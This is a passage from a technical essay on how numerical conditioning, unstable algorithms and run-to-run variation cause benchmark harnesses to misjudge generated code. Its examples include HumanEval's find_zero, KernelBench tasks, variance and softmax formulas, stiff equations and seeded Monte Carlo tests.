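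The condition number links the two errors. Suppose x̂ exactly solves the system with b + Δb in place of b. Subtracting Ax = b from Ax̂ = b + Δb gives A(x̂ − x) = Δb, and therefore

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ × ‖Δb‖.

Since b = Ax, it is also true that ‖b‖ ≤ ‖A‖ × ‖x‖. Multiplying the two inequalities and dividing by ‖x‖ × ‖b‖ gives

‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ × ‖Δb‖ / ‖b‖.

The forward error is thus at most the condition number times the backward error. If A can also change by the same relative amount as b, the bound roughly doubles.

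A numerically stable solver keeps the backward error near the unit roundoff, and no solver can be expected to do much better, since just storing the input causes an error of that size. In single precision, the forward error for the supports can reach about 40,000 × 6e-8, or 2.4e-3, which is much larger than a relative tolerance of 1e-4 allows.

Single-precision numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart. Measured in units of that spacing, 1.0001 is 838.86 units above 1, which rounds to 839. The spacing above 2 is twice as wide, so 2.0001 rounds to 838 units above 2. Subtracting the equations then gives 839 x₂ = 838, and the solver returns about [1.0012, 0.9988]. The subtraction is exact, so nearly all of the error comes from rounding 1.0001 and 2.0001 to single precision. The forward error is 1.2e-3, twelve times the tolerance, so the harness rejects a correct program.

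### Checking the residual

A harness can avoid this false rejection by checking how well the output satisfies the equations. The residual is b − Ax̂, and dividing it by the size of the numbers involved gives the scaled residual

η = ‖b − Ax̂‖ / (‖A‖ × ‖x̂‖ + ‖b‖).

This is exactly the backward error when A and b may both change by the same relative amount. The harness can compute it from its own copy of A and b, without an expected value. It should use double precision even if the program uses single precision, because the rounding error in a single-precision residual can be as large as the residual itself.

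The table compares three outputs for the supports. The last column divides the scaled residual by the unit roundoff of single precision.

| Output | Forward error | Scaled residual | Multiple of unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1.0012, 0.9988], from the single-precision solver | 1.2e-3 | 4.5e-8 | 0.75 |
| [1.001, 1.001], both forces 0.1 percent too large | 1.0e-3 | 5.0e-4 | 8,400 |
| [0, 2], the whole load on one support | 1 | 1.7e-5 | 280 |

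A tolerance on the forward error ranks the first two outputs in the wrong order. The output [1.001, 1.001] is slightly closer to the true solution, but its forces add up to 2.002 kilonewtons instead of 2, an error that rounding in a stable solver would not cause. Its scaled residual is about 10,000 times larger than that of the other output.

LAPACK, the linear algebra library behind NumPy's solvers, is tested in a similar way. Its test programs divide the residual by the product of ‖A‖, ‖x̂‖ and the unit roundoff, and accept results up to a few tens. Leaving ‖b‖ out of the divisor at most roughly doubles the result for a good solution.

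The threshold has to be this small. A scaled residual of 1.7e-5 looks small next to the tolerances of 1e-2 or 1e-3 that many benchmarks use, and a threshold of 1e-4 would accept [0, 2]. For single precision, a threshold of 1e-6 would accept the solver's output and reject both wrong answers. For double precision, the threshold could be around 1e-14.

No threshold helps with this system in half precision. The unit roundoff is 4.9e-4, so [0, 2] is well within rounding error. The entry 1.0001 is stored as 1, which makes the two rows of A identical. The stored system then has infinitely many solutions, including [1, 1] and [0, 2].

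### When the user needs the answer itself

Whether a small residual is enough depends on how the result will be used. An engineer designing a foundation under both supports needs only the total force, which is well-conditioned and equals 2 kilonewtons for both [1, 1] and [0, 2]. An engineer choosing the strength of each support needs the separate forces, which are ill-conditioned, and [0, 2] would be badly wrong.

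Regression has the same problem when two explanatory variables are almost identical. Very different coefficients can then give nearly the same predictions. A residual check is adequate if the user wants predictions, but not if the user wants to know each variable's effect.

If the input is exact and the user needs the separate values, the task can require double precision. The forward error for the supports is then at most around 1e-11, and a relative tolerance of 1e-4 works. If the input comes from measurements, more digits in the calculation do not help. When the engineer knows the position of the load only to within 0.05 millimetres, the force on the second support could be anything from 0 to 2 kilonewtons. A benchmark that stores 1 as the expected value would test whether programs reproduce a number that the data do not determine.

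### HumanEval's root-finding task

HumanEval's task 32, `find_zero`, uses a residual check. The program receives the coefficients of a polynomial of odd degree, which always has at least one real root, and must return a root. In OpenAI's published version, the test draws 100 polynomials of degree 1, 3, 5 or 7 from a fixed random seed. Their coefficients are whole numbers from −10 to 10, with 1 in place of 0. The harness evaluates each polynomial p at the returned point x and requires |p(x)| < 1e-4. EvalPlus uses the same limit on its added inputs.

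Some tolerance is unavoidable because many roots have no exact representation. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of generated code in the proof language Lean, found that every generated specification for this task required an exact root, while the benchmark's own specification required only an approximate one. The Lean version represented numbers as fractions, and the only real root of x³ + 2 is not a fraction, so no program could have satisfied the generated specifications.

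How accurate the root must be depends on how steep the polynomial is there. One polynomial that the test's rules allow is

p(x) = x⁷ − 10(x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x + 1).

The polynomial has a root just below 11, where its slope is about 1.95 million. An output that misses this root by 1e-10 is correct to about eleven digits, but the polynomial's value at that output is 2e-4, so the test rejects it. OpenAI's reference program repeatedly halves an interval containing the root until the interval is at most 1e-10 wide, which does not guarantee that the program would pass on every polynomial the test could draw.

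Flat polynomials cause the opposite error. The rules also allow x³ − 3x² + 3x − 1, or (x − 1)³, whose only root is 1. At x = 1.046, its value is 0.046³, or 9.7e-5, so a root that is wrong by 4.6 percent passes. Because the slope at the root is zero, the condition number is infinite, and even a stable double-precision program may find the root only to within about 1e-5. A tolerance of 1e-6 on the root itself would therefore reject correct programs.

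An example in the documentation of a root-finding package, hosted by JuliaHub, is more extreme. It searches for a zero of

(2x cos x + x² − 3)¹⁰ / (x² + 1)

and confirms that the value at the returned point is at most 1e-14, while a comment warns that the error in x "can be largish". The tenth power makes the function so flat that every x within about 0.016 of the root meets this limit. The search starts at x = 3, where the value is already only 6e-14.

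People who test their own root finders also face these difficulties. In *What's the right way to QuickCheck floating-point routines?* (byorgey, 2019), a programmer checks that a polynomial is close to zero at each returned root, and says they still don't know how to write a reasonable test suite.

The harness can improve the check by scaling the residual. For a polynomial with coefficients cᵢ, it divides |p(x)| by the sum of |cᵢ| × |x|ⁱ, the total size of the polynomial's terms. The output near 11 then scores 5e-12 and the output 1.046 scores 1.1e-5, so a threshold of 1e-9 classifies both correctly. Multiplying the polynomial by a constant also no longer affects the result. The threshold would still accept an output of 1.002 for the triple root, so a task that needs an accurate root should avoid such polynomials.

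EvalPlus's developers have had to repair this task several times. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, they removed extreme inputs in version 0.1.7, corrected the contract in version 0.2.0, and fixed the oracle, the part that decides whether an output is right, in version 0.2.1. A contract states which inputs are valid, for example by requiring an even number of coefficients. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks, because a program's behaviour on invalid inputs doesn't show whether it is correct.

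The task still caused problems after the repairs. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) left it out when testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, because a bug made the added test incompatible with the single number that the reference program returns. He kept it for a smaller model, which he graded through a different path. In the audit by Usami and colleagues, EvalPlus's own reference program failed on seven added inputs, and steep polynomials may also be the reason. Another possible cause is a search that never converges, a fault that *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* found in the Lean benchmark's reference program for the same task.

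### Two architectures that KernelBench cannot judge

A better check solves much of the problem for both `find_zero` and the supports, but in two KernelBench tasks the expected values are too inaccurate. KernelBench tests whether a model can write fast GPU code for all or part of a neural network, and compares the code's output with that of a PyTorch reference program. The reference runs in single precision, and both tolerances are 0.01.

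For *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) needed a correct GPU program for each task so that they could plant faults in it. They had a language model write these programs and kept only those whose output matched the reference. This gave them a program for 48 of the 50 complete architectures, but no candidate passed for the other two. They then ran the reference programs for those two in double precision, and in both cases the result differed from the single-precision output by more than the benchmark's own tolerance.

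In `48_Mamba2ReturnY`, this happened at 352 positions. The program adds up random parameters that have no upper limit and then takes exponentials of the sums, so its outputs reach 1e20. An exponential turns an absolute error in its input into a relative error in its output. If rounding shifts a sum by 0.02, the result changes by 2 percent, which is more than the tolerance allows for large values. Such a shift is quite possible in single precision when a running total becomes large, since neighbouring numbers near 100,000 are 0.0078 apart. The algorithm probably contributes to the error too, because the function that computes the sums this way in the original Mamba code is named `segsum_unstable`.

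`45_UNetSoftmax` had 9,379 violations, and the largest difference was 0.74. The harness allows a difference of 0.02 when the expected value is 1. The network repeatedly applies a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, followed by batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean and rescales the values to a standard spread. When the list is long, the shares are small and differ little from each other. The normalisation enlarges these differences and their rounding errors by the same factor. If each of three blocks enlarged the errors a hundredfold, an error of 1e-7 could become 0.1.

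The program that Du and colleagues had to reject for this architecture differed less from the single-precision reference output than that output differed from the reference's double-precision output. They conclude that no single-precision program can be judged on the two tasks and that reported scores on them are noise. A program that calls the same PyTorch functions in the same order could still pass, because it would make the same rounding errors. The test would measure similarity to the reference, so a more accurate program could fail.

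KernelBench-Verified, an earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, missed the problem, and it supplies hidden tests for both architectures. It filters out NaN and infinite outputs, but a value of 1e20 passes the filter.

### Finding such cases before release

Benchmark makers can check tasks for ill-conditioning before publishing them. For a linear system, they can compute the condition number directly. NumPy's `numpy.linalg.cond` gives 40,002 for the supports, slightly different from the value above because it uses another norm. For large systems, LAPACK can estimate the number with little extra computation by reusing the factorization the solver has already computed.

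The tolerance then has to be wider than the condition number times the unit roundoff.

A problem with a large condition number can still be solved accurately. The system x₁ = 1, 0.000001 x₂ = 0.000001 has a condition number of one million, but a program can solve it with two divisions and almost no error. The condition number is large only because the equations have very different scales, and multiplying the second equation by a million reduces the condition number to 1.

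Most tasks involve more than one linear system and have no ready formula for their condition number. The makers can instead multiply each input number by 1 + δ, choosing a different random δ for each, with a size near the unit roundoff of the format the generated programs will use. They then rerun the reference program in double precision and record how much the output changes. For the supports, raising the last entry of b by a relative 6e-8 changes the forces by about 1.2e-3, so even one such run shows that a tolerance of 1e-4 is too narrow.

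The changes must be independent, because scaling both entries of b by the same factor only scales the solution by that factor and doesn't show how well conditioned the problem is. With many inputs, random changes can miss the most sensitive combination, so several runs are necessary, and the largest change in the solution is only a lower estimate of the sensitivity.

Rerunning the reference program in higher precision and comparing the outputs, as Du and colleagues did, measures the program's actual error on the test inputs. If the reference uses double precision, the rerun needs quadruple or arbitrary precision. The comparison also reveals errors from an unstable algorithm, which perturbing the inputs may miss, but it does not separate them from the effects of conditioning.

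Comparing single- and double-precision results can also miss an ill-conditioned problem. Suppose the harness stores the supports' data in single precision and gives the same stored numbers to a single-precision and a double-precision solver. Both solve 839 x₂ = 838, and their results agree to about seven digits, although both are 1.2e-3 away from the solution of the system as written. Perturbing the inputs exposes the sensitivity immediately, so it is worth both comparing precisions and perturbing the inputs.

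When a task fails these checks, its makers can require double precision, check a scaled residual, or ask for a quantity that the data determine well. Choosing a better-conditioned input is often simplest. For example, if the supports are at 1 and 2 metres, the condition number drops from 40,000 to 9, and a stable single-precision solver has an error of about 5e-7.

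## Unstable algorithms that pass easy tests

A program can also give a badly wrong answer to a problem that is well-conditioned or only mildly ill-conditioned. The algorithm is then the cause, because it may produce intermediate numbers much larger than the answer or let small errors grow from one step to the next. A numerically stable algorithm avoids this because its rounding errors change the answer little more than a tiny change in the input would. Unstable algorithms are easy to miss because they usually work well on the small, round numbers that people tend to use in tests.

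### Variance in one pass

The sample variance of 4, 7, 13 and 16 is 30. Their mean is 10, the squared deviations from it are 36, 9, 9 and 36, and the total of 90 divided by n − 1 = 3 gives 30. This calculation goes through the data twice, once for the mean and once for the deviations. A popular shortcut needs only one pass, because it adds up the values and their squares at the same time:

variance = [sum of squares − (sum)² / n] / (n − 1).

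For these four numbers it gives (490 − 1600/4) / 3, which is also 30. The two methods are algebraically identical.

Adding the same amount to every value should leave the variance at 30. In double precision, the one-pass formula returns the following.

| Added to each value | One-pass variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 10 million | 30 |
| 100 million | 29.33 |
| 1 billion | −170.67 |

With a billion added to each value, the exact sum of squares is 4000000080000000490, and the formula should subtract 4000000080000000400 from it. Doubles of this size are 512 apart, so they cannot hold the last three digits of either number. After rounding at each step, the program subtracts 4000000080000000512 from 4000000080000000000 and gets −512, which it divides by 3 to get −170.67. A variance cannot be negative, and a program that then takes the square root gets NaN.

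This loss of digits is called cancellation. The subtraction is exact, but it removes the leading digits that the two numbers share and leaves mostly their earlier rounding errors.

The data explain very little of the error. Changing each of the four large inputs by the unit roundoff can change their variance by at most a relative 4.4e-8, and the two-pass method returns exactly 30. A stable method can also work in one pass. Welford's algorithm keeps a running mean m and a running sum of squared deviations S, and updates both for each new value x, the k-th in the list:

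m_new = m + (x − m) / k
S_new = S + (x − m) × (x − m_new).

This method never squares a large number, and it also returns 30 when a billion is added to each value. The shortcut has the same problem with NIST's NumAcc4 dataset, described earlier. The sum of squares is about 1e17, where adjacent doubles are 16 apart, but the sum of squared deviations is only 10.

Single precision fails much sooner. Adding just 10,000 to the four values makes the one-pass formula return 32.

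In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the formula in a GPU program that GPT-5.5 wrote to rescale groups of values to a standard mean and spread. With inputs between 0 and 1, the program's error was below 1e-4, within the tolerance of 1e-3. When they tripled the inputs, the largest error rose to 0.236.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cancellation, but that explanation is incomplete. Tripling a set of values multiplies both the variance and the square of the mean by nine, so cancellation loses the same share of the digits as before. However, the program applies a non-linear function and adds a constant before it computes the variance, which may change the ratio of the variance to the squared mean. They also write that leading models "consistently" use the unstable form because it needs fewer passes through memory, but they give no count.

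The same formula appears in another GPT-5.5 program, which is presented as a genuine speed-up. An earlier step in that program limits the values to between −1 and 1, so the mean cannot become large, and cancellation is serious only if the values in a group are almost equal.

### The small root of a quadratic

The textbook formula for the roots of ax² + bx + c is

x = [−b ± √(b² − 4ac)] / 2a.

In double precision, the quadratic formula gives exactly −1 and −2 as the roots of x² + 3x + 2. The roots of x² + 10⁸x + 1 are very close to −10⁸ and −10⁻⁸, and the formula computes only the first accurately. For the second, the program adds −10⁸ to the square root of 10¹⁶ − 4, which is about 10⁸ − 2 × 10⁻⁸. Doubles just below 10⁸ are 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the square root rounds to 10⁸ − 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. Adding −10⁸ and dividing by 2 then gives −7.45 × 10⁻⁹, which differs from the true root by 25 percent.

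The problem itself is well-conditioned. The small root is roughly −c/b, so changing b by 1 percent changes the root by about 1 percent. A stable program first computes the large root, where the formula adds two numbers of the same sign. It then divides c/a, the product of the roots, by the large root, which gives −1e-8 to full precision.

Even this input does not expose the fault under NumPy's default tolerances, because the computed root differs from the expected value by 2.5e-9 and the default atol allows 1e-8. The test rejects the root if atol is set to 0 and rtol is left at 1e-5. The scaled residual from the previous section also exposes the fault, since it is about 0.15 for the computed root, far above the threshold of 1e-9.

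The input has to be extreme as well. With b = 10,000 instead of 10⁸, the relative error in the small root is only 1.1e-9, which most tolerances allow.

### Exponentials that overflow

To turn a list of numbers into shares, softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all of them:

shareᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ).

A softmax computed directly from its formula turns the inputs 1 and 0 into shares of 0.731 and 0.269. The inputs 100 and 99 should give the same shares, because only the differences between inputs matter. But e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7e43, and the largest single-precision number is about 3.4e38. Both e¹⁰⁰ and e⁹⁹ overflow to infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. Overflow begins at an input of about 88.7 in single precision and 11.1 in half precision.

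The standard remedy is to subtract the largest input from every input before exponentiating, so that 100 and 99 become 0 and −1 and no exponential exceeds 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) notes that PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow all do this. KernelBench often uses test inputs between 0 and 1, which cannot show whether a generated program also subtracts the largest input.

Overflow can produce a wrong number instead of a NaN. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) points out that the sum over a long list can overflow. Suppose a list contains 1,000 inputs of 85. Each exponential is 8.2e36, which fits in single precision, but their sum of 8.2e39 does not. The program then divides each exponential by infinity and returns 0 for every share, when each should be 0.001. This output passes a test with an absolute tolerance of 0.01.

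Very negative inputs cause underflow, in which a number too small for the format becomes 0. If every input is −110, every exponential underflows in single precision, and the program divides 0 by 0. Subtracting the maximum also prevents this, because the largest input becomes 0 and its exponential is 1.

Subtracting the maximum does not protect against cancellation in later steps. When developers train one model to imitate another, their programs commonly compute the softmax of each model's outputs and subtract one set of probabilities from the other. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* explains that this loses precision when the two sets are nearly equal. A tester would need two nearly equal sets of outputs to reveal this fault, which an input of 100 would miss.

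### Time steps that are too long

The solution of y′ = −1000y with y(0) = 1 falls rapidly towards zero. Explicit Euler, the simplest numerical method for such equations, moves forward by a time step h along the current slope:

y_new = y + h × (−1000y) = (1 − 1000h) × y.

The result shrinks only if 1 − 1000h lies between −1 and 1, so h must be below 0.002. With h = 0.01, each step multiplies y by −9. After ten steps the program returns 3.5 billion, but the true value is 3.7e-44.

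The same failure would occur in exact arithmetic. The method is correct only in the sense that its output approaches the solution as h shrinks. On the milder equation y′ = −y, the same program with the same step returns 0.366 at t = 1, where the true value is 0.368, so it passes a test with a tolerance of 1 percent.

Implicit Euler uses the slope at the end of the step instead of the beginning, which gives

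y_new = y / (1 + 1000h).

This shrinks for every positive h. Implicit methods take more computation per step, because for most equations the program has to solve for y_new.

The step limit causes the most trouble when the solution changes slowly. The solution of y′ = −1000(y − cos t) with y(0) = 1 stays close to cos t, and steps of 0.01 would be short enough to trace that curve. But explicit Euler needs steps below 0.002, because with longer steps any small deviation from the curve grows. At t = 1 the correct value is 0.5411, and explicit Euler with h = 0.01 returns about −1e90. Equations like this are called stiff, meaning that stability requires much shorter steps than tracing the solution does.

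This equation is also a better test than y′ = −1000y, whose solution at t = 1 is too small to represent in double precision, so a program that always returned 0 would pass that test.

Library solvers usually choose their own step length, so a program that uses an explicit solver on a stiff problem may fail a benchmark through an error or the time limit, without ever returning a wrong number. *Improving Interoperability in Scientific Computing via MaRDI Open Interfaces* (2025) gives the example of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test equation, with its stiffness parameter set to 1,000. SciPy's explicit solver failed with the warning that the "problem is probably stiff", while an implicit solver succeeded.

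### Choosing inputs by the way a program can fail

These examples suggest that a tester should first look for places where a plausible program could subtract nearly equal numbers, overflow, underflow or take steps that are too long, and then write at least one input for each.

Random inputs can miss large numerical errors. *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar, 2026) compared ways of finding inputs that cause large errors in 21 numerical routines. In a routine that adds up a list, random search found no error, while FPGen, a tool that analyses the code to search for bad inputs, found a relative error of 100 percent. For a routine that computes skewness, a measure of asymmetry, the largest relative errors were 2.5e-11 with random inputs and 25.7 with FPGen.

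In this search, the best of four language models found a larger error than FPGen in nine routines, a smaller error in nine, and a similar error in three.

The input with the largest error may be a poor test, because the problem may be ill-conditioned there. FPGen also reached an error of 100 percent for compensated summation, a stable method that tracks the digits each addition loses. No ordinary double-precision program could be expected to pass on such an input. To screen out these inputs, a tester can write a stable and an unstable program and keep only the inputs on which the stable one passes and the unstable one fails. The four values with a billion added qualify, because the two-pass method returns 30 and the shortcut returns −170.67.

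An input can meet this condition and still be unfair if nobody would expect it from the task description. For example, an offset of a billion is unfair for a program that computes the variance of exam marks between 0 and 100. It is fair for one that processes timestamps, because computers often store time as the number of seconds since 1970, which is now about 1.8 billion. The task should therefore state the range of inputs and the number format. This may prompt a model to choose a stable method it would not otherwise have used, but if the task leaves these details out, people can dispute whether a failure was fair.

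*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes a softmax program whose specification covered every possible input, including NaN. GPT-5-fast's program took the maximum with a function that ignores NaN, while the reference passes NaN on. The checker rejected all five attempts for this reason, although the two methods agree on all other inputs. Opus-5-fast copied the reference's behaviour exactly and passed that check.

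The same question applies to a much larger audit. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) retested 2,638 generated GPU programs that another system had accepted. Their tests included inputs around 1e6 and 1e-6, other array shapes, and arrays with NaN and infinity in known positions. They found at least one violation in 62.1 percent of the programs. The most common violation was replacing a NaN or infinity with an ordinary number.

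Shah and Shrestha concede that the programs' authors may never have intended to support such inputs, but count the violations anyway because each program was meant to replace a specific PyTorch module that passes NaN on. Without this test, 42.9 percent of the programs have a violation. Specifying in the task that all inputs are finite would settle in advance whether programs must handle such inputs.

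### Whether language models recognise the faults

A model that can spot unstable code might avoid writing it, or help a tester find it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (2026) introduces InterFLOPBench, a benchmark of 90 short C programs with 1,130 test samples. Models must read the code, without running it, and name which of six kinds of error it will produce: cancellation, unsafe comparison, division by zero, overflow, underflow or NaN.

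The benchmark scores models with F1, which combines the share of a model's warnings that are right with the share of real errors it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Across the 17 models evaluated, the average F1 was 0.83 for division by zero but 0.65 for underflow and 0.62 for cancellation. The paper's abstract reports 14 models and slightly different averages.

Division by zero is often visible in the code, but cancellation depends on the size of the numbers being subtracted, which the model has to track through the calculation. Models also tended to miss overflow in an intermediate step when the final result was small enough to represent. The best models still scored above 0.9 overall, and larger and more recent models did better on the subtle errors. Adding precise definitions of the errors to the prompt raised the F1 of reasoning models by up to 0.19.

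The expected answers came from FPChecker, a tool that checks a program for floating-point errors as it runs, and some were wrong. The answers from gpt-oss-120b, one of the best models, differed from FPChecker's on 86 samples, and the model was right on 28 of them. The wrong expected answers were corrected in the benchmark.

They deliberately left another group unchanged, in which FPChecker reports no error although the output has lost at least 26 bits of precision. For example, when x is 1e-16, a program that computes log(1 + x) returns 0 because 1 + x rounds to 1, but the correct result is about 1e-16. A model that reports such an error loses points, so the scores slightly understate what models can detect.

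### How often generated code is unstable

InterFLOPBench measures whether models recognise errors in code they are given, not how often they write unstable code themselves. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure that frequency directly, and the closest ones also count faults other than instability.

Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to rewrite 2,037 inaccurate expressions in a more stable form. At least one model succeeded on 67.2 percent of them, while Herbie, a tool that searches for more accurate versions of a formula, succeeded on 93.7 percent. The models did best when a known identity solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, replaced 1 − cos u with 2 sin²(u/2). For u = 1e-8, the original returns 0 in double precision, and the new version returns the correct 5e-17.

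Models also improved 79 of the 129 expressions on which Herbie failed. But stabilising a formula can introduce new mistakes. With a single prompt, 34 percent of Opus 4.8's rewrites that kept the structure of the expression no longer computed the same function. Because the models were asked to improve stability, these results may overstate how careful they are in ordinary programming.

In *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery*, Chen and Yin (2026) had three models each write a solver for stiff equations using only Python and NumPy. They then ran the solvers on 117 held-out problems from systems biology.

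| Model | Problems its solver passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.8 | 98.3% |

A solver failed a problem if it did not converge, returned a NaN or infinity, exceeded the computing budget, or was off by more than 1e-4. Instability can cause any of these failures, but so can a slow or inaccurate method. The comparison divides the error by the expected value or by 1, whichever is larger, so a solver could return 0 for a concentration of 0.00005 and pass. Each percentage describes a single program, so it does not show how often the model would write a good one.

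*SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose a solver for equations that look stiff because of large coefficients but simplify to ones that an explicit solver handles easily. On the equations that simplify through trigonometric identities, GPT-4.1 chose an explicit solver in 21.7 percent of cases with a minimal prompt, and in all cases when the prompt told it to simplify first. Choosing an implicit solver for these equations wastes computing time but does not make the result unstable, so the test gives little evidence of how often models make the more dangerous mistake of using an explicit solver on a stiff equation.

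Gaonkar and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,000 differential equations with solutions written by GPT-4.1. They discarded every candidate whose numerical solution differed from the exact one by more than 1 percent. This guards against wrong expected values, but it also removes problems on which a model's usual solver fails, which would be the most useful ones for measuring instability.

*CodePDE* (2025), a system in which language models write solvers for partial differential equations, reports that generated solvers are prone to instability but gives no separate rate for it. For the equations of compressible fluid flow, only 16.6 percent of solvers written in a single attempt had no bugs of any kind. The system prompts the model to repair a solver that produces NaN or infinity. This check would catch a softmax that returns NaN but would miss a variance of −170.67, because that value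 is finite.

Rerunning generated programs in higher precision, as Du and colleagues did with reference programs, would measure rounding faults more directly. If the result changes substantially on an input where the problem is well-conditioned, the algorithm is unstable. In 50-digit arithmetic, the one-pass formula returns 30 for the four values after a billion is added to each. Explicit Euler would need a different check, such as a shorter time step.

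## Correct outputs that differ between runs and machines

A program with a stable algorithm can still return different numbers on different machines, or even in two runs on the same machine. Most of these differences affect only the last few digits, and an ordinary tolerance covers them. But if a program uses random numbers or simulates a chaotic system, its correct outputs can differ in nearly every digit, so a harness has to test it another way.

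### The order of a parallel sum

Programs add up long lists faster by splitting them among threads that run at the same time and then combining the partial sums. The order of the additions depends on how the program divides the list and on which thread finishes first. As shown earlier, 1e16 + 1 rounds back to 1e16 in double precision, so adding the list 1e16, 1, 1 from left to right gives 1e16. If one thread adds the two ones first, the total is 1e16 + 2.

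In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) summed lists of random numbers before and after shuffling them. The two sums differed by up to 3.2e-14 for 10,000 numbers and up to 4.3e-13 for a million. The relative differences stayed below 4e-15, so a relative tolerance of 1e-12 would have allowed all of them. But some tests of CP2K, a program for quantum mechanical simulations, have tolerances as low as 1e-14. If such a tolerance is absolute, a harmless change in the order of a sum can make the test fail.

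They also ran one parallel sum ten times on the same processor with the same data and got five different results, ranging from 2.3542548638889717e-07 to 2.3542548638889731e-07. When they forced the additions into a fixed order, all ten runs matched. A fixed order helps with debugging, where bit-for-bit identical results are often critical, according to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024). It doesn't solve the harness's problem, because a generated program won't necessarily add in the same order as the reference program. More accurate summation doesn't guarantee identical results either, according to *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013).

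The differences can also grow if later steps use the sum. Shanmugavelu and colleagues cite earlier work on an iterative equation solver in which the accumulated error approached 20 percent after six or seven iterations, even in double precision.

### Fused operations and compilers

When a compiler translates a program into machine instructions, it may merge a multiplication and an addition into the fused multiply-add described earlier, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a program computes √(x² − y²) with x = y = 0.1. Without fusing, both squares round to the same number and the result is 0. With fusing, the computer may subtract the rounded y² from the exact x², which gives −8.3e-19, and the square root of that is NaN.

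Wang and Rubio-González (2025), in *LLM-Based Program Generation for Triggering Numerical Inconsistencies Across Compilers*, measured how often outputs differ between compilers for programs designed to expose such differences. Their tool, LLM4FP, used GPT-4.1-mini to write 1,000 short C programs. About half the time, it gave the model an earlier program whose output had differed between compilers and prompted it for a new variant. The researchers compiled each program with gcc and clang for a CPU and with nvcc for a GPU, at six optimisation settings, and compared the outputs of each pair of compilers bit by bit.

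| Compiler setting | Comparisons that differed, out of 3,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation, fusing switched off | 657 | 22% |
| No optimisation | 759 | 25% |
| Level 1 | 811 | 27% |
| Level 2 | 811 | 27% |
| Level 3 | 662 | 22% |
| Level 3 with fast-math | 1,081 | 36% |

The outputs differed in 4,781 of the 18,000 comparisons (26.6 percent). The rate was 11.9 percent for Varity, an older tool that generates random programs. The fast-math option had the highest rate because it lets the compiler rearrange arithmetic in ways that break the floating-point standard.

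Fusing and optimisation explain only part of the disagreement, since 22 percent of the comparisons differed with both switched off. Another cause is that nvcc has its own library for functions such as the sine, and this library can round differently. But gcc and clang share a library and still disagreed on about 9 percent of the programs with fusing and optimisation off. Those results differed in 13 of 16 digits on average, far more than rounding causes in a well-conditioned calculation. Some of the programs may have been ill-conditioned, and others may have contained undefined behaviour, meaning code whose effect the C standard leaves open. Wang and Rubio-González told the model to avoid undefined behaviour but could not rule it out.

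The output of ordinary generated code should differ less often, and many of the differences would fall within a normal tolerance. A harness can remove much of this variation by compiling the generated and reference programs with the same compiler and settings, and leaving fast-math off.

### Library and hardware versions

A new version of a library can change an algorithm or a default setting, so the same program can produce different output. *DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 1,000 data science problems adapted from Stack Overflow, therefore fixes the version of every library it uses.

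Keeping software versions fixed is harder when the task includes installing the software. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published results by running the papers' code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the benchmark, describes a question about a classifier's true positive rate for which Python 3.12 with recent libraries gave a different answer from the Python 3.6 used in the original paper. An agent that installs current libraries has made no mistake unless the task names the versions.

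When Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeated parallel sums thousands of times on three types of GPU, the average and spread of the differences also depended on the type of GPU.

### What a fixed seed tests

A Monte Carlo program estimates a quantity by averaging over random samples. To estimate π, it can pick random points in a square with sides of length 1 and count those within a distance of 1 from one corner. The quarter circle containing those points has an area of π/4, so four times the fraction of points inside it estimates π.

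The random numbers come from a generator, which turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence. Test writers often fix the seed, run the reference program once and store its output as the expected value. This makes the reference program's output repeatable, but another correct program may use the same sequence differently and so produce a different output.

Suppose the generator returns 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. A program that draws x and y in turn gets the points (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2). Both lie inside the region, so it returns 4. A program that draws all the x values first gets (0.9, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.2). Only (0.3, 0.2) lies inside, so it returns 2. With a million points, both programs would come close to 3.14, but their digits would still differ.

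One CORE-Bench question asked for a p-value from a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the data at random. The paper's script set the random seed in a line at the top. Nadgir and colleagues found that an agent that reran only the bootstrap would skip that line and get different random samples.

Comparing seeded outputs tests the sequence of random calls as well as the method. Like other stored outputs, seeded ones suit tasks that translate or speed up an existing program. For other tasks, the harness can pass the random numbers to the program as input and specify how to use them, or test the output statistically.

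### A band with a known false rejection rate

Let σ be the standard deviation of one sample. If the N samples are independent, their sum has variance Nσ², so their mean has variance σ²/N and a standard error of

s = σ / √N.

For large N, the mean is approximately normally distributed around the true value. A harness that accepts results within k × s of that value then has a false rejection rate of

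r = 2 × (1 − Φ(k)),

where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below k. If 20 independent tests must all pass, a correct program fails at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − r)²⁰.

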